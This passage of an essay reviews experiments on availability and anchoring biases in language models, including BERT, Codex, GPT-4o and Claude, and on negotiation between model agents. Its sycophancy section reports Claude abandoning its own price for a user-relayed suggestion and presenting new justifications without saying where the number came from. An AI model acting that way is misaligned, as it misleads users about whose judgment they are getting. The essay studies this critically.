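| 10,000 | 47.0 | 67.0% | 7.3% | 74.6% |
| 25,296 (all) | 52.0 | 72.0% | 8.3% | 80.4% |

The scores for the negative class peak at 100 examples instead of rising steadily. At that point, BERT answered "negative" to almost everything and could barely recognise an interaction. With ten examples, its most common answer was "effect", although a typical sample of ten would contain eight or nine negative sentences. A model learns very little from ten examples, so this may reflect which words BERT already rated as likely near medical text.

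### The uniform guess as a standard

In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad replies that a uniform guess is the wrong standard for a system that has learned the base rate, meaning how common each class is. A Bayesian reasoner starts from a prior and updates it using the description. If the description contains no information, the prior stands, and here it strongly favours "negative". Thorstad adds that this use of objective availability is especially harmless because the model draws on everything it has stored rather than on an unrepresentative sample that happens to come to mind. The test set was skewed in the same way as the training set, so the base rate BERT learned was the right one for new sentences.

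His other objection is that the score depends on how finely the annotators divided the alternatives, which shouldn't affect whether a guess is rational. If they had used one label for all four kinds of interaction, the uniform guess for "negative" would rise from 20 to 50 percent. The fully trained model's score would then fall from 52 to 22, even though it called the same prompts negative.

These objections are enough to reject the uniform standard. But Thorstad also suggests that the data show, if anything, too little reliance on prior knowledge. This is harder to defend. The fully trained model answered "negative" 72 percent of the time, below the base rate of 85.2 percent. But after 100 training examples, it did so 97.7 percent of the time, which by the same reasoning would be too much reliance.

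Neither comparison works, because Lin and Ng counted only BERT's top answer to each prompt. Someone who knows the base rates and nothing else should answer "negative" every time, and will be right 85.2 percent of the time. Someone who gives each answer as often as it is true will do worse:

$$0.852^2 + 0.062^2 + 0.049^2 + 0.031^2 + 0.006^2 \approx 0.73$$

Guessing uniformly is right only 20 percent of the time, so it gets the worst possible bias score, even though it is the best strategy for someone with no other information.

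Psychologists call the second strategy probability matching, and both people and animals use it. In *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, Zaroukian told GPT-4o mini that 70 of 100 coin flips, or 70 of 100 balls drawn from a bag, had come out one way. When the model had to predict one more outcome, it nearly always chose the more common one. When it had to predict ten, it chose the more common one 81 percent of the time for coins and 84 percent for balls, whereas probability matching would give 70 percent and the best strategy 100 percent.

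Thorstad makes two factual slips about the experiment. He says the model was GPT-3, which Lin and Ng used only to write paraphrases for a separate experiment on framing, but this doesn't affect his argument. He also says the bias increases with the amount of training data, and his explanation is that a model rightly becomes more confident of the base rate as it is trained on more examples. But a random sample of 100 sentences already estimates the base rate to within about seven percentage points, so growing confidence can't explain why the share of negative answers then fell from 98 to 60 percent and rose again to 72.

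### What the blanked-out sentences still reveal

The fall probably occurred because the prompts weren't really free of content. Replacing the medical terms leaves phrases such as "competes with" in place, and 80 of the 100 prompts came from sentences about interactions. Suppose that a phrase is five times as likely in a sentence about an interaction as in a negative one. The probability that the sentence is negative is then

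$$\frac{0.852}{0.852 + 5 \times 0.148} \approx 0.54$$

instead of 0.852. "Negative" is still the best single answer here, but stronger wording could change that. A phrase would have to be about 27 times as likely in advice sentences as in negative ones to make "advice" the best answer, which is plausible for something like "should not be taken together".

A perfect reader would answer "negative" to only 20 of the 100 prompts if the remaining words always revealed the class, and to all 100 if they never did. BERT answered "negative" to 72, which is between these limits, so the test can't show whether it relied on the base rate too much, too little or by the right amount. After 100 examples it had apparently learned the base rate and little else, and further training taught it to use the wording. It is unclear why the share of negative answers later rose again.

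A better test would vary the base rate by training one copy of the model on data that are half negative and another on data that are 85.2 percent negative, with the same kinds of sentences in each class. For any given prompt, the second copy's odds of "negative" should then be about 5.8 times the first copy's (0.852/0.148). A larger ratio would show that the model relies too much on frequency, and a smaller ratio would show that it relies too little.

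Lin and Ng did train a model on 2,000 sentences from each class, but they report only its mistakes on ordinary test sentences. They had to repeat some training sentences because the classes other than "negative" were too small to supply 2,000 different ones. When the model misclassified sentences about effects, mechanisms or advice, it still most often called them negative. Lin and Ng conclude that the class with the most varied sentences can act as the majority even when it isn't the largest. This explanation is sensible, but it weakens the comparison with availability, because the lean towards "negative" evidently doesn't depend on that class having more examples.

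A correct estimate can still be a poor basis for a medical decision. If missing an interaction is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a pharmacist should check any pair of drugs with more than a one in eleven (about 9 percent) chance of interacting. By that rule, even a sentence with no information about whether two drugs interact should prompt a check, since 14.8 percent of the sentences in the data describe an interaction. This is a reason to adjust how people use the model's answers, and it would apply even if the model were perfectly rational.

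### Where a uniform standard makes sense

The placeholder and the uniform standard both come from *Calibrate Before Use*, by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), where they suited the task better. In one experiment, GPT-3 had to label a film review after seeing a few examples labelled positive or negative. The dataset had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so a general lean towards one label would cause mistakes. After one example of each kind, GPT-3 still gave "N/A" a 61.8 percent probability of being positive.

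Zhao and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the probability of each label by its probability for "N/A". For a review that GPT-3 considered 60 percent likely to be positive, the corrected scores would be

$$\text{positive: } \frac{0.60}{0.618} \approx 0.97 \qquad \text{negative: } \frac{0.40}{0.382} \approx 1.05$$

and the label would change to negative. Across a range of tasks, the correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

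For the drug sentences, the same correction would discard an accurate base rate. With that base rate, a phrase five times as likely in sentences about interactions as in other sentences should raise the probability of an interaction to 46 percent. If the model had to treat a sentence with no information as equally likely to be negative or not, the probability would be 83 percent.

Zhao and colleagues traced GPT-3's bias toward certain answers to three causes. The first was majority-label bias, a tendency to repeat answers that are frequent among the examples in the prompt. When GPT-3 completed factual statements after four examples, it repeated one of the four example answers 50.2 percent of the time, although one of them was correct only 24.7 percent of the time. The second was a tendency to produce words that are common in pretraining data. In a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3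 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". The third was a tendency to repeat the answer that came last in the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative.

A preference for the majority label can be partly reasonable. Someone with no idea what proportion of reviews are positive, who then sees three positive ones out of four, should estimate the proportion at about two-thirds:

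$$\frac{3 + 1}{4 + 2} \approx 0.67$$

Calling nearly everything negative because the only negative example came last is much harder to justify than favoring the most frequent label. Thorstad treats Lin and Ng's result as majority-label bias, but their labels were frequent in the fine-tuning data, and thousands of fine-tuning examples are far better evidence of a base rate than four examples in a prompt.

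The effect has since become weaker in some models. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) includes a similar test with film reviews, in which larger models and models fine-tuned to follow instructions relied less on the majority label. But the effect also appears with medical images. In *BiasICL* (2025), models diagnosed skin cancer and collapsed lungs more often as the share of positive examples in the prompt rose.

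### The square of a sum

Jones and Steinhardt looked for availability bias in Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. Programmers often square several numbers and then add them, for instance to calculate a distance. They seem to need the square of a sum less often. With the numbers 3 and 4, the results are quite different:

$$3^2 + 4^2 = 25 \qquad (3 + 4)^2 = 49$$

Jones and Steinhardt conjectured that the first order is more common on GitHub, the code-sharing site on which OpenAI trained Codex, but they didn't count how often each order appears there. They combined three operations on a pair of numbers (sum, difference and product) with four operations on a single number (square, cube, quadruple and square root), and asked Codex for programs that applied them in each order.

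Codex's accuracy was 50 percent when the single-number operation came first and 17 percent when it came second. Among the combinations where reversing the order led to an error, 75 percent of the programs used the presumably more common order. In one case, the researchers asked for a program that squares the sum of its inputs, and Codex correctly named it "square_sum" but wrote code that squares the inputs before adding them.

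There were only twelve combinations, and some can't reveal this mistake, because the square of a product is the same as the product of the squares. Jones and Steinhardt also tried a version in which the prompt gave the program's name and a description of what it does, instead of a command. Accuracy was 54.1 percent. Of the errors, 27.2 percent replaced the rarer order with the more common one, and none did the reverse. We would expect that asymmetry if frequency were the cause, though most of the errors were of some other kind.

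Thorstad discusses Jones and Steinhardt's anchoring experiment but not this one, and his defence of BERT doesn't carry over to it. A blanked-out sentence leaves the base rate as one of the few things to go on, whereas a request to square a sum states what the right answer is. Suppose that programmers want a sum of squares 20 times as often as the square of a sum, but that only one in a hundred of those who want it would ask for the wrong thing. The odds that a request to square the sum means what it says are then

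$$1 : (20 \times 0.01) = 5 : 1$$

So even someone with a strong prior should follow the request. The more common program would be the better guess only if more than one in 20 of the people who wanted that program described it wrongly.

The people who asked for the program wanted one that worked, so by their standard Codex was wrong, even though its training rewarded predicting what is on GitHub, including code that doesn't match its description. Jones and Steinhardt note that producing likely text can conflict with what people intend.

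### Probable answers to exact questions

The error could still have two sources. Codex might have processed the request correctly but given too much weight to the common program, or it might have processed the request so poorly that the common program was a sensible guess.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem in tasks with only one right answer. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode messages by moving every letter back 13 places in the alphabet. It was right 51 percent of the time when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. It also struggled with less common versions of the code. It decoded one message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

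McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

Only one message fits a given piece of code, so the first factor on the right should rule out every other message, however common. But a model that decodes imperfectly leaves several candidates open, and how probable each one is in general then affects its choice. For example, suppose the decoding favours the correct word over another by nine to one, but the other word is 20 times as common. The combined odds then favour the wrong word by 20 to 9. People reading a smudged letter also rightly consider what the writer is likely to have said.

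On this account, a model that decodes badly may be giving frequency a reasonable weight, and the fault is in its decoding. The same may be true of Codex. Its program is wrong in either case, but calling the error "availability bias" suggests that Codex gives frequency too much weight, which error rates alone can't show. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models literally carry out this calculation. They also argue against evaluating language models as if they were people, since next-word prediction gives models weaknesses that human tests may miss.

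Frequency also matters in tasks that call for judgment. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested models on whether one sentence follows from another. The models were more likely to be wrong when the frequency patterns they relied on were weak or pointed to the wrong answer. Fine-tuning on this task made them more sensitive to these patterns.

### Reasoning models and familiar puzzles

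If models depend on frequency because they decode poorly, models that work through a problem step by step should depend on it less. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the letter-shifting task still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely.

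The frequency of the task itself mattered less. For instance, o1 scored 100 percent when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 percent when using the second letters, which people rarely do. But it used far more thinking tokens for the second task, so a task's rarity can increase the computation a model uses even when it barely affects accuracy.

Other researchers have altered well-known puzzles so that the famous answer no longer applies. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) includes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle in which the rabbits are permanently infertile. A model without reasoning correctly answered that their number stays the same. A reasoning model rejected that interpretation as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary and gave the usual growing sequence.

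In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), reasoning models answered about a fifth of the altered puzzles with the original puzzle's solution. All the models did better when the researchers moved the altered puzzles to a different setting, which suggests that the familiar wording caused errors on problems the models could otherwise solve.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tests whether models fail altered puzzles because they treat the changes as misprints and answer the question the user probably meant. Small changes to primary-school problems often cut the scores of strong reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, by more than 60 percent. When the researchers added a note saying that the problems contained no mistakes and that the model should answer them exactly as written, scores improved somewhat, but most of the loss remained. Suspected misprints therefore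 can't account for most of the errors.

More recent models still have this problem. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models answered real riddles and questions that sound like riddles but have a straightforward answer. They looked for a trick in 82.7 percent of the real riddles and 49.7 percent of the straightforward questions. The models partly distinguished the two, but they often answered a straightforward question as if it were a riddle because it was written like one.

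### Frequency and ease of recall

None of these experiments tests the availability heuristic directly, because frequency in training differs from ease of recall. In the famous-names experiment, frequency and ease of recall gave opposite answers. BERT's bias towards the most frequent label in its training data reflects frequency itself, which the heuristic is supposed to approximate.

Researchers still tend to conflate frequency with salience. *CogBias* (2026), a recent set of tests for biases in language models, links these biases to information that appears "frequently or saliently" in training data. Salience is closer to what made the famous names memorable, and a test that measures only frequency leaves it out.

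How easily a model recalls a fact can also depend on more than how often the fact appeared in training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between facts that a model has stored and facts that it can readily produce. Across 13 models, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were stored but not directly accessible. The gains were largest for obscure facts, which suggests that frequency does affect recall. But they were also large for reversed questions, such as asking who was born in a certain village when texts usually say where a certain composer was born. The reversed question is harder than the direct one, even though both rely on the same fact, which appeared the same number of times in training.

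This gap would make a proper test possible. A researcher could find two groups of equal size in the training data, such as painters from two countries, where a model recalls the members of one group more easily. The researcher could measure ease of recall by counting the thinking tokens the model needs to name them, much as psychologists time people's answers, and then ask the model which group is larger. A model that consistently chose the group it recalls more easily would be making the mistake Tversky and Kahneman described. Lin and Ng asked BERT to label sentences, and Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex to write programs, so neither experiment required a model to judge how common anything was.

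## Anchors in coding, pricing and negotiation tasks

Jones and Steinhardt's main evidence of anchoring also came from Codex. They put a flawed program before the one they wanted Codex to write, then checked whether its answers repeated parts of the flawed one. Because the anchor was code rather than a number, they couldn't calculate an anchoring index, so they counted how often lines from the flawed program reappeared.

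### A flawed function before the problem

Jones and Steinhardt used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function (its name and inputs), an English description of what it should do, and a few example inputs with their correct outputs. Each also comes with a correct solution and a set of tests, and a program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

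Before each problem, the researchers inserted an anchor function with the same name and inputs. It began with up to eight lines of the correct solution and ended with lines that made it wrong. In the "print-var" version, the wrong lines printed each input. In the "add-var" version, they joined the inputs as text and returned the result. The original problem and the same correct lines came next, and the model had to continue from there.

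One problem asks for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. This was its anchor function, with comments added:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    ret = set()               # from the correct solution
    for e1 in l1:             # from the correct solution
        for var in [l1, l2]:  # planted
            print(var)        # planted
```

The correct solution goes on to compare each item in the first list with each item in the second. Codex continued differently:

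```
        for var in [l1, l2]:  # same loop as the anchor
            if e1 in var:     # true of every item in l1
                ret.add(e1)
    return sorted(ret)
```

Codex kept the planted loop but replaced the print statement with a check that looks sensible. The check is whether an item from the first list is in either list, which is always true, so the program returns the whole first list. In one of the problem's examples, the lists are [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] and the answer is [2, 3], but Codex's program would return [2, 3, 5, 8].

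The table shows some of the results for Codex. The number of problems falls because the researchers left out any problem whose whole solution would have appeared in the prompt.

| Correct lines supplied | Problems | Accuracy without anchor | Accuracy with print-var | Accuracy with add-var | Print-var loop reused | Print-var anchor copied exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 | 32.9% | 34.1% | 32.3% | 12.8% | 7.3% |
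| 1 | 127 | 47.2% | 29.9% | 33.1% | 60.6% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 117 | 51.3% | 36.8% | 39.3% | 47.9% | 17.1% |
| 4 | 99 | 60.6% | 46.5% | 38.4% | 32.3% | 14.1% |
| 8 | 47 | 70.2% | 57.4% | 40.4% | 31.9% | 14.9% |

When the prompt included at least one correct line, Codex reused the planted loop in 32 to 61 percent of its solutions and the print statement in 26 to 45 percent. Between 3 and 11 percent of all its solutions contained the loop and still passed the tests. The anchors also lowered the accuracy of CodeGen, a model from Salesforce. With eight correct lines, the add-var anchor cut its accuracy from about 45 percent to 13 percent.

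The researchers counted exact copies to check whether the models were merely repeating the anchor function. Exact copies account for only part of Codex's reuse. With two correct lines, for example, 48 percent of its solutions contained the loop, but only 17 percent were exact copies. CodeGen mostly copied the print-var anchor. With eight correct lines, 64 percent of its solutions contained the loop and 55 percent were exact copies. At most about 12 percent of either model's solutions were exact copies of the add-var anchor, although its last line often reappeared. In another control, the researchers gave the anchor function and the requested function different names, and Codex's results were similar.

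### Relevant code and a clear specification

In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad raises three objections to calling this an anchoring bias. One is that Jones and Steinhardt sometimes describe the models as adjusting their solutions but offer no process tracing to show this. This is correct. Codex writes a program from start to finish and can't go back to change a line, so its answers contain no series of attempts moving away from the anchor. The exact copies look more like repetition than adjustment. But the objection applies only to claims about the process. Jones and Steinhardt set out to find systematic errors without knowing their mechanism, and a model can give an anchor too much weight without adjusting from it.

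Thorstad also objects that the anchor function is relevant, because it resembles a correct solution and contains the opening lines of one. Jones and Steinhardt would therefore have to show that the models relied on it too much, which they don't try to do. The first row of the table lends this objection some support. When the anchor function contained no correct lines, Codex seldom reused the loop and its accuracy barely changed. This is what we would expect if Codex gave more weight to code that more closely resembled a real solution.

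Repetition would also explain this result. When the researchers supplied correct lines, Codex began writing after the same text that came just before the planted lines. A model trained to predict text learns that a repeated passage usually continues as it did the first time. Codex received the anchor function's correct lines again after the problem, so the anchor added only the planted code and a second copy of the function's first line.

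In Jones and Steinhardt's experiment on framing, Codex also copied code unrelated to the task. The function before the problem came from a different, randomly chosen problem, and its body was a single useless line, such as one that reports an error or returns "False". Codex reproduced that line in 62 to 93 percent of its answers, depending on the line, and its accuracy fell from 33 percent to between 2 and 11 percent.

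Thorstad's remaining objection could apply even to this result. Codex and CodeGen learned mainly from helpful text, which rarely included programmers' attempts to mislead them. It could therefore be reasonable for them to treat everything in a prompt as relevant, just as readers of a research paper presume that its author hasn't lied about the studies it describes. For example, if the first function in a file is an unfinished placeholder, the next may well be one too.

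But assuming that the earlier function is relevant doesn't determine how to use it. When a programmer writes a function and then starts another with the same name, adding a description and examples, the second is probably meant to replace the first. The earlier function is then useful as a draft to improve, but copying it exactly wouldn't help.

The best reply to Thorstad is that the prompt also contains a specification, made up of the description and the examples. A function that prints its inputs and returns nothing can't be the answer to a request for a sorted list, however much weight the anchor deserves. An earlier draft can make some programs more probable than others at first, but once the specification is taken into account, any program that contradicts the examples should have a probability near zero. The draft should then influence only the choice among programs that fit the specification.

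Some of the errors can't be excused even if Codex often can't tell which programs fit and similar code is then its best guess. Of the 127 problems with one correct line, Codex solved 60 without an anchor and 38 with the print-var anchor. It therefore got at least 22 problems wrong when the flawed function came first, though it could solve them without it. A programmer who did the same would have made a mistake, so these are errors on the surrogate account too. They may not be errors of weighing evidence, though, because a habit of continuing repeated text would also produce them.

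To measure overuse, researchers could vary how reliable the earlier functions are. A prompt could show several earlier functions with their test results. Most of the functions would pass in one condition and fail in the other. A model that weighs evidence well should reuse more code in the first condition. A simpler test would label the anchor function as having failed its tests. If accuracy still fell, it would be hard to argue that the model had good reason to trust the code.

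Researchers would also need to include correct drafts, because reusing code may be a good policy overall. Suppose that a correct draft raised Codex's accuracy from 47 to 90 percent, while a flawed one lowered it from 47 to 30. If a proportion *q* of drafts are correct, reuse helps on average when

$$43q > 17(1 - q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.28$$

The habit would then help a programmer whose drafts are usually right, but a model that checked each draft against the examples would help more.

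### Suggested prices

A recommended price can't be tested the way code can, so it is harder to tell when a suggested price has misled the model. The suggestion can affect the answer as evidence of the right price, as an instruction to name a certain price, or as pressure to agree. It is noise only if it is none of these, like a number from a fair wheel.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, collected more than 350,000 recommendations from two small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model played a senior pricing strategist and recommended a launch price for a premium cotton T-shirt. The brief gave a cost of $12 per shirt, a target profit margin of at least 50 to 60 percent, and competitors' prices of $40 to $95 for premium shirts and $100 to $180 for luxury ones. When given no suggestion, Claude recommended an average price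 of $63.71 and GPT-5.4 Mini recommended $56.97.

In the other conditions, the prompt included a sentence saying that one of seven sources had suggested a certain price "to be the right price". The sources were an intern, a colleague, the user's manager, a consulting firm, McKinsey, an earlier analysis and another language model. The table gives the average shift across these sources. It also gives each shift as a share of the distance between the model's average price without a suggestion and the suggested price. This share corresponds to the weight *w* on an anchor.

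| Suggestion to Claude | Shift | Share of distance | Suggestion to GPT-5.4 Mini | Shift | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | 2% | $10 | −$5.26 | 11% |
| $30 | −$4.35 | 13% | $26 | −$8.30 | 27% |
| $52 | −$5.38 | 46% | $47 | −$4.51 | 45% |
| $78 | +$6.41 | 45% | $70 | +$11.42 | 88% |
| $100 | +$5.40 | 15% | $90 | +$17.76 | 54% |
| $160 | +$5.20 | 5% | $160 | +$12.74 | 12% |
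| $1,000 | +$0.48 | under 1% | $1,000 | +$5.55 | under 1% |

Both models gave less weight to suggestions far from their usual price, as a person would if they treated the suggestions as evidence. A suggestion of $78 may reflect knowledge of the market, while one of $1,000 mostly shows that its source is unreliable. It is therefore odd that GPT-5.4 Mini raised its price by more than $5 after the $1,000 suggestion.

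Claude's price also depended on who made the suggestion. When the suggested price was $52, Claude moved 23 percent of the way towards it if it came from an intern and 68 percent if it came from McKinsey. GPT-5.4 Mini was less consistent. A suggestion of $70 raised its price by about $11 or $12 whoever made it, but the model largely ignored an intern's suggestion of $47 and followed McKinsey's. When an intern suggested $58, the model's own median price, its average rose to $63. Anchoring can't explain that rise, because the average ended up further from the suggestion than it was without one.

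Some of the influence may come from the model treating the suggestion as an instruction. GPT-5.4 Mini recommended exactly $58 in 82 percent of cases when the $58 suggestion came from the user's manager, compared with 45 percent when it came from McKinsey and 59 percent when there was no suggestion. A firm hired for its pricing advice should be at least as good a source as a manager, but a user who mentions the manager's view may be hinting at which answer would be welcome.

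Cohen and Hage-Youssef found that the suggestions had much the same influence when briefs gave costs and margins as wide ranges, or left out the target margin and the cost of acquiring customers. But a model that treats a suggestion as evidence should rely on it more when its other information is worse, and there are some signs of this. When the brief left out those two figures, Claude moved 52 percent of the distance toward the $52 suggestion, up from 46 percent, and 49 percent toward the $78 one, up from 45 percent. GPT-5.4 Mini's share rose from 45 to 65 percent for the $47 suggestion and stayed roughly the same for the $70 one.

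These results don't show whether the models gave the suggestions too much weight. Nobody knows the right price for the shirt or how often McKinsey would find it, so *w\** cannot be calculated. Every suggestion also came from a source that presented it as right, so Thorstad's presumption of relevance applies here at least as well as it does to code. The results may not hold for other models. Cohen and Hage-Youssef tried Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which showed little sensitivity to suggestions, but they dropped it because its answers were unreliable.

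### Deference to the user

A model may also recommend the suggested price because the user seems to want it. AI researchers call this kind of excessive agreement sycophancy. It differs from anchoring, in which the number changes the model's estimate. A sycophantic model may recommend the higher price for the shirt even though its estimate hasn't changed.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef's second experiment helps to separate the two. They let each model recommend a price first, then asked whether it was sure and gave the same sentence about the suggested price. If the model still didn't adopt the price, they repeated the challenge up to four times. These are the percentages of answers that matched the suggestion exactly:

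| Suggestion | Before the model answered | After one challenge | After up to five challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, $52 | 23% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Claude, $78 | 15% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Claude, $100 | 0.1% | 64% | 99% |
| Claude, $160 | 0% | 13% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, $47 | 5% | 26% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, $70 | 7% | 32% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, $90 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, $160 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

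The suggestion is equally good evidence whether it comes before or after the model's answer, so an adviser who only weighed evidence should reach about the same price either way. The challenge does add a little information, because it shows that the user has read the recommendation and still has doubts. But repeating the challenge adds almost none, and Claude's adoption of the $160 price still rose from 13 to 83 percent. If each challenge had simply given Claude another independent 12.6 percent chance of switching, the total after five would have been

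$$1 - (1 - 0.126)^5 \approx 0.49$$

so the repetition itself seems to have made Claude more likely to give in.

The pattern of Claude's answers also depended on when the suggestion came. When the $78 suggestion came first, Claude's average price rose from about $64 to $70. If Claude had either adopted or ignored the suggestion each time, it would have had to answer $78 about 45 percent of the time to reach that average. It did so only 15 percent of the time, so it must often have settled on a price in between, as anchoring predicts. Claude's response to a later challenge looks like deference. When its original price was far from the suggestion, it nearly always either adopted the suggestion exactly or stayed within $2 of its original price. For moderate suggestions, the source hardly mattered any more, and at $52 Claude adopted the intern's price 99 percent of the time and McKinsey's 100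 percent of the time.

In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48 for a shirt and described it as a premium basic. Claude was then told that an intern had suggested $160. It recommended $160 and called the shirt a luxury item, without mentioning the intern in its justification. A manager who wanted an independent opinion would have received the intern's price back with new reasons. An adviser can reasonably accept a client's decision, but should make clear that the client made it.

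On the surrogate account, deference and anchoring are different failings. A consultant who gives in to a client may not have changed their own estimate, and psychologists would call this conformity, as in Asch's line experiments. Researchers can't tell the two apart if they record only the final price. To separate them, they could attribute the same number to the user in one condition and to a stranger in another, or tell the model that the user wants it to depart from the suggested number if the evidence supports a different estimate.

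Even after five challenges, Claude adopted the $10 price in only 13 percent of conversations and the $1,000 price in none. Cohen and Hage-Youssef find the contrast between $10 and $160 striking because they consider the two prices equally indefensible, but Claude had a better reason to resist $10. The shirt costs $12 to make, so it would lose money on every sale at that price, whereas $160 easily meets the target margin and falls within the luxury range.

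GPT-5.4 Mini was sometimes more resistant to suggested prices once it had given an answer. A $10 suggestion lowered its average price by about $5 when made before the model answered, but had no effect when made in a single challenge afterward. Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that challenges move both models more than earlier suggestions do, but in this case the earlier suggestion had the larger effect. The model's own first price may have acted as a competing anchor, or the model may have tended to stay consistent with its earlier answer.

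### Opening offers in a negotiation

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models bargain over 161 items from an online marketplace, twice for each item. The buyer and the seller each had a target price. In one condition, the seller's instructions explained the anchoring effect and told it to make an opening offer above its target. In another, the seller had the same instructions, but the buyer's instructions warned it about the tactic and suggested ways to respond.

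The researchers scored each deal from the buyer's side. A score of 1 means the buyer paid its target price, and 0 means it paid the most it should have accepted. The researchers set this limit at 70 percent of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's, and did not give it to the models.

| Model playing both sides | No anchoring instructions | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
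|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |

All four buyers paid more when the seller opened high, but a buyer can pay more without thinking the item is worth more. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4o, the seller of an apartment had a target of $2,550 and the buyer a target of $1,530. If the buyer opened at its target and the two split the difference between their opening offers, a seller who opened at $2,550 would get $2,040 and one who opened at $2,750 would get $2,140. The buyer would pay $100 more because of the bargaining rule, even if it valued the apartment the same.

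Takenami and colleagues print both versions of this negotiation:

| | Seller's offers | Buyer's offers | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchoring instructions | $2,550, $2,300, $2,150 | $1,530, $1,900 | $2,150 |
| Seller opens high | $2,750, $2,650, $2,450 | $1,530, about $1,900 | $2,450 |

The buyer made essentially the same offers in both negotiations and then accepted the seller's third price, so the higher opening didn't raise its counteroffers. The seller conceded less after opening higher and hinted that the price might include some utilities, so the two deals weren't for quite the same thing. This is only one pair of negotiations out of hundreds, but it shows why a higher final price is weak evidence of anchoring. The seller's instructions probably changed how it bargained throughout, as well as its first offer. To keep negotiations from breaking down, the researchers also told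 the buyer it could pay more if the item was really good or came with extras.

A better test would be to ask the buyer privately, after the opening offer, what the item is worth. Another would be to use a scripted seller whose opening price varies between runs but whose later offers stay the same.

An opening offer is usually some evidence of what a seller will accept, like the asking prices that estate agents saw in Northcraft and Neale's study. The warning makes the offer weaker evidence, because the buyer then knows that the seller has inflated it. A warned buyer should lose less, and all four did, although GPT-4o improved only slightly. Thorstad suggests that attempts to remove anchoring effects may fail because the effects weren't biases in the first place, so the attempts push people in the wrong direction. That can't explain GPT-4o's small improvement, because the warning was true,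 so the buyer had good reason to discount the offer.

Takenami and colleagues also had two reasoning models play the buyer, and concluded that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. The table shows how much each buyer's score fell when the seller opened high:

| Buyer | Seller | Fall without warning | Fall with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.20 |
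| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | Qwen2.5 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

The conclusion holds for QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5. But without a warning, o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o. The warning also came with advice to remember the target price, make a low counteroffer and ask the seller to justify the high price, so the reasoning models may just have been better at following this advice. They also paid less than the ordinary models when the seller had no anchoring instructions, so they seem better at bargaining in general.

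### A percentage question and a forecasting task

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) studied how language models make economic and financial decisions, but their one question about anchoring isn't financial. It comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article and asks for a percentage, like the question that followed the wheel of fortune. They asked each model this question 100 times. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the answer classed as rational every time, and Llama 3 70B gave the typical human answer every time. Claude 3 Opus gave the rational answer 43 times and the human one 57 times.

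If the anchor was plainly random, Llama's answers are errors. The other models' success is less informative, because they may have known the true percentage or recognised the experiment. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are also weak evidence about current systems.

Another of their experiments has a feature that the coding, pricing and negotiation studies lack, which is a known correct weight for a number. The models saw a chart of 40 past values and had to forecast the next ones. Each value depended on the one before it:

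$$x_{t+1} = \mu + \rho x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here *μ* is a constant, *ε* is random noise, and *ρ* measures how much of the latest value's distance from the long-run average carries over to the next value. If the average is 100, the latest value is 120 and *ρ* is 0.5, the best forecast is 110. Someone who forecasts 115 gives the latest value too much weight, 0.75 instead of 0.5.

Bini and colleagues don't call this anchoring, and the latest value is evidence about the next one. But the comparison with *ρ* shows whether a model relies on it too heavily. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made forecasts that were too close to the latest value, while the larger models GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave it roughly the right weight.

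## Experiments that separate irrelevant numbers from informative ones

A random number should not change a model's estimate at all, whereas nobody knows how much a consultant's suggested price should change its recommendation. Several experiments therefore use random numbers, and the most useful design compares a model's response to a random number with its response to the same number from a trustworthy source.

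### How much weight a number deserves

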